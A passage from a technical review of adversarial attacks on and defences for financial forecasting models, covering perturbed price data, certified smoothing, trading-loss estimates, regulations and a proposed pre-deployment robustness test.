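The changes for labels 1 and 2 are small enough to be chance, although Chen and colleagues see an obvious improvement for every label except 4. Labels 5 and 7 account for nearly two thirds of the total improvement. Label 4, the most vulnerable pattern, stayed at about 94%. If the label numbers follow the order the paper lists the patterns in, label 4 is the bearish engulfing pattern and label 5 is the shooting star, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

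The larger problem is that the comparison rests on one network per group, although the researchers had 100 of each and could have attacked several. They also don't state how strongly the attack scaled the diagonal in this test. The success rates are similar to those of the January 2020 attack, so it may have been that one, which used much larger scaling of up to 20%. If so, the January network shows roughly how much two undefended networks can differ. Like the undefended network here, it had trained only on unaltered windows, yet the attack's mean success rate against it was 64.36%, much closer to the rate for the defended network. On label 7 the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time, slightly less often than against the defended network. The January network had somewhat different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes an average improvement of eight points between two single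 networks much less convincing.

The rankings are more consistent. In all three networks, labels 4 and 8 were the easiest to attack and labels 1 and 5 the hardest. This suggests that the differences between patterns come at least partly from the patterns or their encoding, not only from chance in one training run.

Even a real fall in the attack's success rate could mean that the network has learned to give the same answer after the pattern has gone. The training method could encourage this, because it keeps an altered window whenever the old network's answer stays the same, even if the window no longer obeys the rules.

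### Perturbing learned features to improve forecasts

In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng and colleagues instead use perturbations to reduce overfitting. They argue that a model trained on fixed prices will overfit because a recorded price is only one sample from a constantly moving process. A good model, they say, should give the same forecast for slightly different prices.

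Feng and colleagues use an LSTM that receives 11 features per day, such as the day's return and the gap between the price and its recent averages. It condenses the window into a short list of learned features, e, and computes a score ŷ = w·e + b, where a positive score means "up". They perturb e rather than the prices, because computing gradients back through every day is slow and the changes on different days could interact. The training loss is the sum of the loss on the original features, a weighted loss on the perturbed ones, and a penalty on large weights.

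The perturbation turns out to be very simple. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where y is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. As long as yŷ is below 1, the most damaging perturbation of length ε is:

r = −ε · y · w / ‖w‖

The perturbation has the same direction for every stock and every day, apart from its sign, and always lowers yŷ by ε‖w‖, so the loss on the perturbed features is max(0, 1 − yŷ + ε‖w‖). On one of the paper's datasets, the defended model's scores run from about −0.6 to 0.6. If the scores also stay in that range during training, the method amounts to giving the ordinary loss more weight and penalising the length of w. This may well reduce overfitting, but it does not simulate price movements.

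They tested the method on two sets of US stocks. ACL18 covers 88 stocks in 2014 and 2015, with the last three months as the test period. KDD17 covers 50 stocks from 2007 to 2016, with 2016 as the test period. Both leave out days followed by a small move, as Ma did with gold.

| Training | ACL18 accuracy | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy | KDD17 MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.90% | 0.104 | 51.94% | 0.026 |
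| Random noise on the inputs | 55.08% | 0.110 | 52.43% | 0.041 |
| Adversarial, on learned features | 57.20% | 0.148 | 53.05% | 0.052 |

The gains over normal training, 2.3 and 1.1 percentage points, are large for a stock forecaster, but three months contain only about 63 trading days, and the 88 stocks tend to move together on each of them. The comparison with random noise can't separate the effect of the perturbation's direction from that of its location, because the random noise goes into the inputs and the adversarial perturbation into the learned features.

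Later researchers have extended the idea to other tasks. *Can Perturbations Help Reduce Investment Risks?* (2023) applies adversarial training to stock recommendation, and *AMA-LSTM* (2024) uses adversarial learning to predict volatility from financial audio recordings. Neither paper is a replication, and only rerunning the original model on newer prices could show whether its gains would hold.

Better accuracy on unaltered prices does not show that a classifier resists attack, because a method that reduces overfitting can improve accuracy without changing resistance. Resistance depends on how far a permitted change in the prices can push an input, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary the unaltered input falls.

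Feng and colleagues checked resistance separately. On ACL18, the proportional drop in accuracy under perturbation was 4.3 times as large for the normally trained network as for the adversarially trained one. But they again perturbed the learned features, which no outsider can reach. A network can also pass this test without becoming more stable. If training doubles the learned features e and halves w, every forecast stays the same, and so does the response to any change in prices, yet a perturbation of length ε to e has half its former effect. To show resistance, they would have had to perturb the prices.

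### What worked against the corrupted price feed

Nehemya and colleagues tested defences against their own attack on a broker's data. They assumed that the defender knows the exact perturbation and that the attacker can't change it, which they call unrealistic. The defences performed poorly even with this large advantage.

One study retrained a forecasting network on a mix of unaltered and perturbed windows, all correctly labelled. When perturbed windows made up 40% of the training data, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90% to about 70%. Directional accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%.

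Both figures have a natural floor of about 50% on these balanced test sets. Retraining roughly halved both the attacker's control and the network's skill, each measured as the excess over that floor.

Retraining is worthwhile only if attacks are very common. Suppose the ordinary network is right 68% of the time on unaltered windows and 53% under attack, close to the earlier estimate. Suppose also that the retrained network is right 59% of the time in both cases, which is optimistic. The retrained network then has better overall accuracy only if more than 60% of inputs are attacks.

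Nehemya and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their broad conclusion that adversarial training is unsuitable for trading, because they retrained on one fixed perturbation and didn't search for a new worst case as the network changed. Still, there is reason to expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy substantially here. The perturbation can shift a five-minute return by over a third of its typical size, so a network that learns to ignore changes of that size will also ignore much of the information it uses to forecast. In a photograph of a cat, by contrast, a change of one grey level hides little of the evidence that the animal is a cat.

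They also trained two detectors to recognise perturbed windows. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares each window with the most similar known ones, failed to detect the perturbed windows. A neural network found more but raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed, so a trader would have to keep retraining them. The researchers suggest the task is hard because it requires learning what normal prices look like, which is nearly the same problem as forecasting them.

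The simplest defence is to buy data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match, which requires no knowledge of the perturbation. This costs money, and unaltered feeds also differ because of errors and delays. Two feeds a moment apart could easily differ by as much as the perturbation, so a trader would have to look for differences that persist. Regulators have an easier task because they can compare many brokers' records afterwards without slowing anyone's trading. The method is useless against perturbations made by placing orders on the exchange, because every unaltered feed shows the same orders.

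### More recent training results

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, compared several defences on the UCR archive, a collection of 128 standard time-series datasets from many fields. One of the defences sends each input through a randomly chosen alteration, such as added noise, smoothing or deleted values. Another averages six networks, five of which use one of these alterations each. Distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first. These are average accuracies for one type of network, with no perturbation larger than 0.1:

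| Defence | Unaltered data | FGSM | PGD | Training time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 48.6% | 43.7% | 1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 80.7% | 57.9% | 53.8% | 22 |
| Randomly chosen alteration | 62.1% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 1.3 |
| Distillation | 80.8% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 3.1 |
| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 62.9% | 55.9% | 6.5 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data by less than two points and recovered about ten points under PGD attack. That is a reasonable trade on these datasets, where the networks were already right more than 80% of the time. But a price forecaster that is right 54% of the time would lose nearly half its advantage over chance if its accuracy fell by the same 1.6 points.

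Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered data. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which concerns equipment for particle accelerators, reports that further training a trained network on PGD examples raised accuracy under attack by between 4.7% and 18.6%, and accuracy on unaltered data by 0.4%. The researchers attribute the gain on unaltered data to a shortage of training data, which the perturbed examples helped to ease. Candlestick networks with 1,500 windows per pattern might benefit for the same reason.

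Some recent work uses financial data, most directly *RobustFTS*, which combines noise scaled to the market's volatility, adversarial training within realistic price limits, and a detector that raises an alarm when networks disagree. The share of predictions that withstood the attacks rose from 12.4% to 73.2%, while the error on unaltered data grew by only 2%. These results are far better than those of Nehemya and colleagues, though the tasks and attacks differ.

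The detector caught 89.4% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5% of unaltered inputs. A program that makes one forecast a minute would get about 20 false alarms in a normal US trading day. If one input in a thousand were an attack, about 98% of the alarms would be false.

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) concerns networks that choose trades to offset a financial risk. The researchers alternated between perturbing simulated price paths and retraining the strategy, and the resulting strategies lost less when the distribution of prices differed from the one expected. Worst-case training is promising here because prices depart from the model's assumptions even without an attacker. However, these networks are not classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about models that recognise candlestick patterns or forecast whether prices will rise or fall.

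There is less evidence about defences for large pretrained forecasters. Zhang and colleagues leave defences to future work and expect balancing robustness and accuracy to be the main difficulty. Zeng and colleagues observe that researchers still test many financial defences on simplified benchmarks.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops a known attack may still fail against a new one. Researchers therefore have to assume that the attacker knows about the defence and searches for perturbations that defeat the whole system. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked forecasts of Google's share price. They list many possible defences without testing them, and warn that most detectors are themselves open to attack. Sokerin and colleagues showed this in the detector experiments described earlier, where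 their attack fooled the classifier and the detector together.

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, attacked an LSTM that tells from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 82% to 59%, and adversarial training brought it back to 81%. But they tested the retrained network on perturbations computed for the old one, so the result shows only that those perturbations no longer work. A new attack computed on the retrained network might have reduced accuracy as much as the first.

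Gradient masking is a subtler way to overestimate a defence. The network's gradient becomes zero or misleading, so FGSM and PGD fail even though small harmful perturbations still exist. Suppose someone protects the linear model from earlier by rounding each scaled price to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change in the price now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing, however large its budget. But trying a few values would reveal that lowering the third price from 0.5 to 0.474 changes the forecast to "down", because the price then rounds to 0.45 and the score drops from 0.1 to −0.05.

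Dong and colleagues note that researchers once proposed such obstacles to the gradient as a defence, and that others later got around them. Typical warning signs of an obstructed gradient include a gradient-free search that does more damage than PGD, as happened with TimeMoE; a perturbation borrowed from a different model that works better than one from the network's own gradient, as with the order-book LSTM; and a one-step attack that beats a repeated-step attack with the same budget. Galib and Bashyal found the one-step FGSM stronger than PGD overall, but they tuned the budgets separately, which may explain the result.

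The candlestick study is less exposed to this problem than most, because its random search queries the retrained network directly and never uses a gradient. Its weakness is that random search might miss many perturbations that a gradient-guided search would find.

There is reason to doubt Han's random alterations, because they are partly meant to make the gradient hard to follow. An attacker who knows about them can compute the gradient many times and average the results, which cancels much of the randomness. Han does not describe testing this. *RobustFTS* also relies partly on random noise, and acknowledges that adaptive attacks need further study. Until someone studies them, 73.2% is best read as an upper limit on how well the defence works.

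Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a game in which the defender chooses a model and an informed attacker then responds to it. They limit the attack by how easily a detector could flag it. For markets this is a more natural limit than the size of the perturbation, since an attacker mainly needs to avoid discovery.

### Guarantees and the noise they require

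A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, so even new, stronger attacks can't succeed within that limit. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes randomised smoothing as the strongest method of this kind. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the input and returns the network's most frequent answer. A small perturbation can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered input overlap heavily with those of the original.

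*Position* (2025) gives the guaranteed radius as:

r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is an L2 norm. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), so a nearly even vote gives almost no protection.

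This is a serious obstacle for price forecasters. Nehemya and colleagues changed 25 closing prices by an average of 0.02%, which gives an L2 norm of at least 0.1% of the price. Ma's largest main budget, one grey level on each of 65,536 pixels, allows an L2 norm of 1. The table shows how much noise a guarantee against each of them would need:

| Share of noisy copies that agree | Radius, as a multiple of σ | Noise per closing price | Noise per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
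|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.80% | 8.0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.39% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.08% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.04% | 0.43 |

A stock that typically moves 1% in a day moves about 0.05% in a minute. To guarantee a forecast on which 60% of the noisy copies agree, the defender would have to add noise about eight times that large to every price, leaving little of the original signal. Guaranteeing a forecast with 90% agreement takes much less noise, but if the network barely beats chance, such high agreement is unlikely to reflect a real pattern in the prices.

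The problem is worse for chart images, where noise of 0.78 would obscure the picture. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) examines this difficulty in general. On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with changes limited to two grey levels per pixel, its best method certified 62.6% of the images and had an accuracy of 78.8% without an attack. Ma's images have about 21 times as many inputs as those photographs.

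Dong and colleagues measured the trade-off on time series from sensors, simulations and recorded movements. These are their results for a single convolutional network on two datasets:

| Noise σ | Chlorine sensor: accuracy | Chlorine sensor: average radius | Movements: accuracy | Movements: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.14 | 82.3% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.24 | 83.1% | 0.81 |
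| 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.23 | 78.5% | 2.08 |

Accuracy on the movement data holds up well under the noise. On the chlorine data, the largest guarantee comes with the lowest accuracy. All the network designs ended up at about 54% or 55% there, which suggests that they mostly gave the same answer regardless of the input. Such a network has a large radius simply because changing the input rarely changes its answer. Price data are probably more like the chlorine data, since their signal is weak.

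Dong and colleagues blanked out different parts of the input and averaged the network's outputs to strengthen the vote. On the chlorine data with σ = 0.4, an attack of size 0.25 succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary network, 55% against the smoothed one and 24% against the best version with blanking. An attack of size 1 succeeded 84% of the time against that same version.

Speed is another limitation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), one prediction for a photograph took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, and computing the guarantee required far more copies. That delay is acceptable for a model that trades on minute bars but far too long for one that reacts to individual orders. Faster hardware shortens the delay, but the defended model still has to do a hundred times as much computation as an undefended competitor.

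*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) points out that the usual robustness guarantees treat each input separately. In a stream of overlapping windows, an attacker who changes one price affects every later window that contains it, up to 25 in the broker experiment, and can plan the next change around the result. A guarantee for a single window therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve over a trading day.

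Researchers have also extended guarantees beyond classification and the L2 norm. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* adapts smoothing to models that forecast several series at once, where an attacker can influence the forecast for one series by changing a few others. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) derives a bound for attacks that control statistical features of a series. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) provide the first guarantee based on dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch or shift in time to match another. They apply it to anomaly detectors, which a trading firm might use to screen its data. Their test data include credit-card transactions but apparently no market prices.

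Their guarantee starts from an ordinary L2 radius r and converts it into a warping distance e:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and otherwise 0

R measures how far the whole series moves between neighbouring points, and M is the largest such movement. The guarantee is zero unless r is larger than this movement. For 25 one-minute prices that typically move 0.05% a minute, R is about 0.3% even if the distance allows a shift of only one minute. The defender would need an L2 radius three times the size of the broker's perturbation to get any guarantee.

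It is also doubtful whether a forecaster should ignore shifts in time. A slight delay doesn't change what a heartbeat is, but a price that arrives a minute late may already be useless to a trader.

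## From a changed prediction to a trading loss

A changed forecast costs money only if it changes a trade. Suppose a trading program would have held a position worth q dollars, and after an attack it holds q′ instead. If the price then changes by a fraction r, the attack changes the program's profit by:

(q′ − q) · r − extra trading costs

A position is positive when the program owns shares and negative when it has sold short, or sold borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. If q′ equals q, the attack causes no trading loss, however many forecasts it changes. The formula assumes that the attack alters the program's data but not the market price.

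### Between the forecast and the trade

A program may trade only when the model's probability for a class passes a threshold, such as 60%. Raising the probability of a rise from 45% to 52% then flips the predicted class but triggers no trade. Lowering it from 62% to 58% cancels a trade without flipping the class, so an evaluation that counts only flipped classes leaves out the lost trade.

How much a threshold helps depends on the attack and the model. The candlestick search from January 2020 stops as soon as the class changes, which tends to leave the network with low confidence in the new class. PGD continues after the class changes until it has taken all its steps. A threshold also filters out few forecasts from an overconfident model. Ma's small network with two images assigned its forecasts an average probability of about 91%, so at least three quarters of them would have passed a 60%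 threshold.

Some trading programs take larger positions when the model is more confident. Suppose the position is 2p − 1 times the maximum, where p is the predicted probability of a rise. An attack that changes p from 55% to 45% moves the position from +10% to −10% of the maximum. Changing p from 95% to 5% moves the position from +90% to −90%, which costs nine times as much if the price then rises.

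Other signals can outvote the attacked model. Suppose a chart model is one of five signals that each vote to buy or sell, and the program follows the majority. If the other four are independent and equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so flipping the chart model's vote changes the trade 37.5% of the time. This protection is weaker if the other signals use the same altered prices, as a moving average would.

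After risk limits cap the size of a position or the total loss, the program still has to carry out the trade. An order to buy at a fixed price may never be filled, and then a false buy signal does no harm. An order at the market price usually executes at once, and the trader pays the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Trading on false signals with such orders therefore costs money even when the forecasts have no predictive value.

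### The same flip rate at different costs

In an invented example, a model forecasts whether a share price will go up, stay flat or go down over the next hour. Over 20 trading days it makes 1,000 forecasts: 200 "up", 600 "flat" and 200 "down". After each "up", a program buys $100,000 of the share and sells it an hour later, paying $20 in trading costs for the two trades together. On average, the price rises 0.05% after "up", falls 0.05% after "down" and doesn't change after "flat". Each purchase therefore earns an average of $50 before costs and $30 after them, so the program makes $6,000. A second program makes the same purchases and also sells $100,000 of the share short for an hour after each "down", at the same cost per pair of trades. It makes $12,000.

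An attacker changes 100 of the 1,000 forecasts without knowing which are right. The flip rate is always 10%, but the expected cost varies:

| 100 forecasts changed | Program that only buys | Program that also sells short |
|---|---|---|
| From "down" to "flat" | $0 | $3,000 |
| From "flat" to "up" | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| From "up" to "flat" | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| From "down" to "up" | $7,000 | $10,000 |

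The buying program stays out of the market when the prediction is "down" or "flat", so changing "down" to "flat" loses it no money. Changing "down" to "up" makes it buy shares that are about to fall, which turns its $6,000 profit into a $1,000 loss.

If the forecasts had no skill, the average price change would be zero whatever the forecast, and each purchase would lose $20 on average. Changing 100 forecasts from "up" to "flat" would then save the program $2,000. But an attacker who knew the outcomes could do far more harm than the table shows. For example, 100 false "up" forecasts just before falls of 0.5% would cost the program $52,000.

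A limit of $500,000 on total holdings would reduce the loss if all 100 changes from "down" to "up" came in the same hour, each for a different share. The program could make only five of the purchases and would lose about $350. If the changes came one at a time, the limit would never apply, and the program would lose the full $7,000.

The attacker also does not automatically gain what the victim loses. Of the $7,000 loss, $2,000 goes to trading costs and $5,000 to whoever sold the shares. To profit, the attacker has to be that seller or find another way to trade on the false forecasts.

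### Bending the trend of a forecast

Some models forecast a path of future prices instead of a class, and a trader may care more about the path's direction than its exact level. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Dominik Luszczynski attacks the direction of forecasts made by N-HiTS, a neural network that combines forecasts at several time scales. It takes 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on daily prices of 360 S&P 500 stocks from May 2015 to May 2025 and attacked its forecasts for 72 others.

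The attack takes repeated small steps, like PGD, but lowers a loss that depends on the slope m of the forecast:

loss = c · exp(−t · d · m)

Here t is 1 if the attacker wants an upward trend and −1 if the attacker wants a downward one, and c and d are positive constants. The attacker can change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price. One version computes the slope from the first and last points of the forecast, and the other computes it from the line that best fits all the points.

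These are the average results, with the error in dollars and the slopes in dollars per day:

| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope between end points | Slope of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Repeated FGSM | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| End points, upward | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| End points, downward | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Fitted line, upward | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
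| Fitted line, downward | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

The upward end-point attack doubled the slope but raised the average error by only 5%, so a firm that monitored only the average error would probably miss it. Repeated FGSM raised the average error by 57% but barely changed the slope.

Part of this contrast comes from how the study measures slope. Luszczynski averaged overlapping 20-day forecasts for each day to form a 200-day line. A slope of 0.034 is a rise of about $6.70 over that line, and doubling it means moving the two ends another $6.70 apart. An attack can do that by changing a few days at each end, which hardly affects an average over 200 days. When the attack had to tilt the whole line, the error rose by 16% for the upward attack and 26% for the downward one, which monitoring might well detect. A trader would also receive only 20 days of forecasts at a time, and the study doesn't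 report how much the slope of a single 20-day forecast changed.

The attack is more realistic than most because it changes the prices themselves and recomputes the model's other inputs, such as moving averages, from them. Each day therefore has the same altered price in every window that includes it. But the attack chooses those prices using the whole 300-day series, including later days, which suits tampering with a stored price history better than altering a live feed. The attacker also needs the model's parameters. The 2% limit on price changes is about a hundred times the average change that Nehemya and colleagues used, though with a limit of 0.5%, the end-point slope still rose by 30%.

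Luszczynski did not simulate any trading, and a doubled slope might not change a trade. The average forecast already sloped upwards, so a program that buys whenever the forecast slopes upwards would make the same trade with or without the attack. A program that buys the stocks with the steepest forecasts would be more vulnerable. The downward attacks removed the average upward trend, so they might change more decisions.

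Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell altered series from real ones, but it did little better than guessing. It was right 52% of the time for the end-point attack and 56% for the fitted-line attack. Its specificity, which here seems to mean the share of altered series it caught, was 28% and 26%, respectively. If each test used 72 altered and 72 real series, which would fit these percentages, the detector caught 20 altered series and raised 17 false alarms for the end-point attack, and caught 19 and raised 10 false alarms for the fitted-line attack.

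A test this small doesn't rule out a better detector. The same kind of network was 93% accurate on series that a generative model had produced to distort the forecast. Comparing the stored prices with another source would be simpler, because closing prices of S&P 500 stocks are public and an unexplained 2% difference would stand out. The software around the model needs protection too, since an intruder there could change the model's inputs or outputs directly.

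### An attack measured in money

Few researchers have measured the profit or loss resulting from an attack. Gallagher and colleagues did so for Google's shares, as described earlier. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) did so for a portfolio in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, but they altered text rather than prices.

Their three models use tweets and past prices to predict whether each of 88 stocks will rise or fall the next day. The researchers assumed that an attacker can't change the prices, because these come from public records, but can post on Twitter. The attacker quotes a real tweet about the stock, replacing one word with a near-synonym. In one example, changing "filled in" to "exercised in" in a tweet about the mining company BHP switched the forecast from a rise to a fall.

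The attack reversed 16% to 17% of correct forecasts when it used the search method that was the better of the two for most of the models. Random word changes reversed 4.5% to 12%.

In the trading simulation, an investor starts with $10,000. Each day, the program divides the money equally among all the stocks the model expects to rise, and sells them at the next day's close. It never sells short. For a model called Stocknet, the attack cost the investor an extra $3,200 over about two years, or 32% of the starting capital. Xie and colleagues calculate this as 75% minus 43%, but don't make clear whether these are final values or gains. If they are final values, the investor lost a quarter of the money even without an attack.

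The $3,200 probably overstates what a real attacker could achieve. Xie and colleagues attacked only correct forecasts, which requires knowing the next day's price. Their data also exclude days when a stock moved by about 0.5% or less, so a wrong forecast would typically lose more than usual. The test set contains only 1,408 forecasts from seven separate periods, so luck could have affected the result.

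The simulation is still useful evidence of how changed forecasts lead to trading losses. Reversing about one correct forecast in six lost about a third of the capital under a trading rule with no confidence threshold, no other signals and no risk limits. An attack on price charts that reversed the same forecasts would cause the same loss under that rule. The experiment does not show that such an attack is possible, and posting a tweet is much easier than altering a firm's price data.

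### What the rules require

Official rules for automated trading mostly control the orders a program sends, and contain much less about the data its models receive.

Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires it to test that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. Each year the firm must validate its systems and simulate cyber-attacks on them. It must also check that they can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

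The regulation also requires automatic checks on every order. These checks block orders with unusual prices or sizes, limit the number of messages, and switch off a strategy after a set number of executions until a staff member restarts it. While the firm is trading, staff must watch for disorderly trading, receive alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all open orders immediately.

None of the regulation's articles mentions adversarial inputs. The stress test doubles the amount of data, whereas a perturbation changes only the content. The requirement about unintended behaviour is broad enough to include adversarial tests, and a simulated cyber-attack could include a corrupted price feed, but the articles don't specifically require either.

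Most of the order checks would miss the attack in the invented example. Each false purchase is worth $100,000, the same as each of the program's 200 normal purchases, so any size limit that allows the normal purchases also allows the false ones. The limit on executions might help, because changing "down" to "up" raises the number of purchases from 200 to 300. It wouldn't help against changes from "up" to "flat", which reduce the number.

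The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, does not count a program as algorithmic trading if it only alerts a trader to an opportunity and no algorithm executes the trade. A candlestick recogniser used in this way would fall outside these rules.

That clarification appears in ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). ESMA acknowledges that neither the 2017 regulation nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. It expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their order checks. It also suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a model or replacing a data feed. The briefing doesn't discuss adversarial inputs either.

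Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts at manipulation, explicitly including adversarial examples. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 15 doesn't apply to trading models. The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year.

The main US rule on automated orders is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers that access, to maintain controls that limit their financial risk and block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) also describes checks on the price and size of orders. These controls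 apply to orders and do not test the forecasts behind them.

Firms still get some of these basic checks wrong. In the *Market Access Rule* section of its 2026 report, FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, criticises firms that exempt certain types of order from the checks or set unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks.

Banks also have guidance specifically on models. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing models on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, comparing alternative assumptions, and checking data quality, but it doesn't list adversarial tests. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

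The guidance covers conventional neural networks, such as a bank's convolutional chart model. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a chatbot that analyses the same chart. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks, the three agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that banks assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, which is relevant to the fear that many models could fail together. A bank could apply this to perturbations that transfer between its own models, but not to models at other firms, which it can't examine.

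In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks, distinct from "poisoning" attacks, which corrupt training data. The taxonomy gives firms and supervisors a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no test that a trading model must pass.

The evidence of real attacks is weak, so regulators have some reason not to require adversarial tests of every trading model. But a firm can't use the existing order checks to find out whether its own model is vulnerable.

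### A test before deployment

The following test is an inference from the experiments described so far, and none of these rules or studies prescribes it. Its main purpose is to avoid the weaknesses that make the experiments' results hard to apply to trading.

1. Decide what the attacker can change: a stored price history, a live feed or the orders on an exchange. For a live feed, compute each change only from data that would already have arrived, and use the same altered price in every window that includes it.
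2. Change the prices before the software scales them, computes indicators or draws the chart. Keep the altered prices valid, for example by rounding them to the exchange's price steps, and then process them exactly as in normal use. For charts, this will usually require a search by trial and error.
3. Try several sizes of change, measured against the typical movement of one bar.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size and the same number of tries. If these do nearly as much damage, the model is unstable even without an attacker.
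5. Choose a target, such as making the model forecast "up" as often as possible, and don't use the true outcomes to pick which forecasts to attack.
6. Report the results for each class, with a table of which answers changed into which, alongside the model's skill on unaltered data.
7. Run the complete trading program, including its thresholds, other signals, limits and costs, on the original, randomly changed and attacked data. If the attack alters only a feed, the simulated trades must execute at the true market prices.

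The loss under attack minus the loss under random changes is the part that depends on a deliberate attacker. It can be hard to measure because profits vary so much by chance. Suppose the share in the invented example typically moves 0.4% in an hour. The result of one $100,000 trade then varies by about $400, and the total for 100 independent trades by about $4,000. The $7,000 cost of changing "down" to "up" would usually show in the results for 20 days. Ordinary gains and losses could easily hide the $2,000 cost of changing "flat" to "up", and a firm would need about 1,600 changed trades to distinguish an average cost of $20 from zero. The table of changed answers is more precise over short periods, so a firm needs both the table and the measured loss.

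When an attacker places orders on the exchange, other traders may react. A firm could test its program against such attacks in a simulated market like Byrd's, although the result would depend on how realistic the other simulated traders are.

The firm should repeat the test when it retrains the model, because a new version may have different weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues similarly call for stress tests throughout a financial model's life, from training to monitoring in use.

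If the test reveals a costly weakness, the firm could retrain the model to resist attacks, require agreement from a signal that uses independent data, or trade less on the chart model's forecasts. In the invented example, changing "down" to "up" causes a $7,000 loss. Halving the trades would reduce that loss to $3,500, but it would also halve the normal profit.
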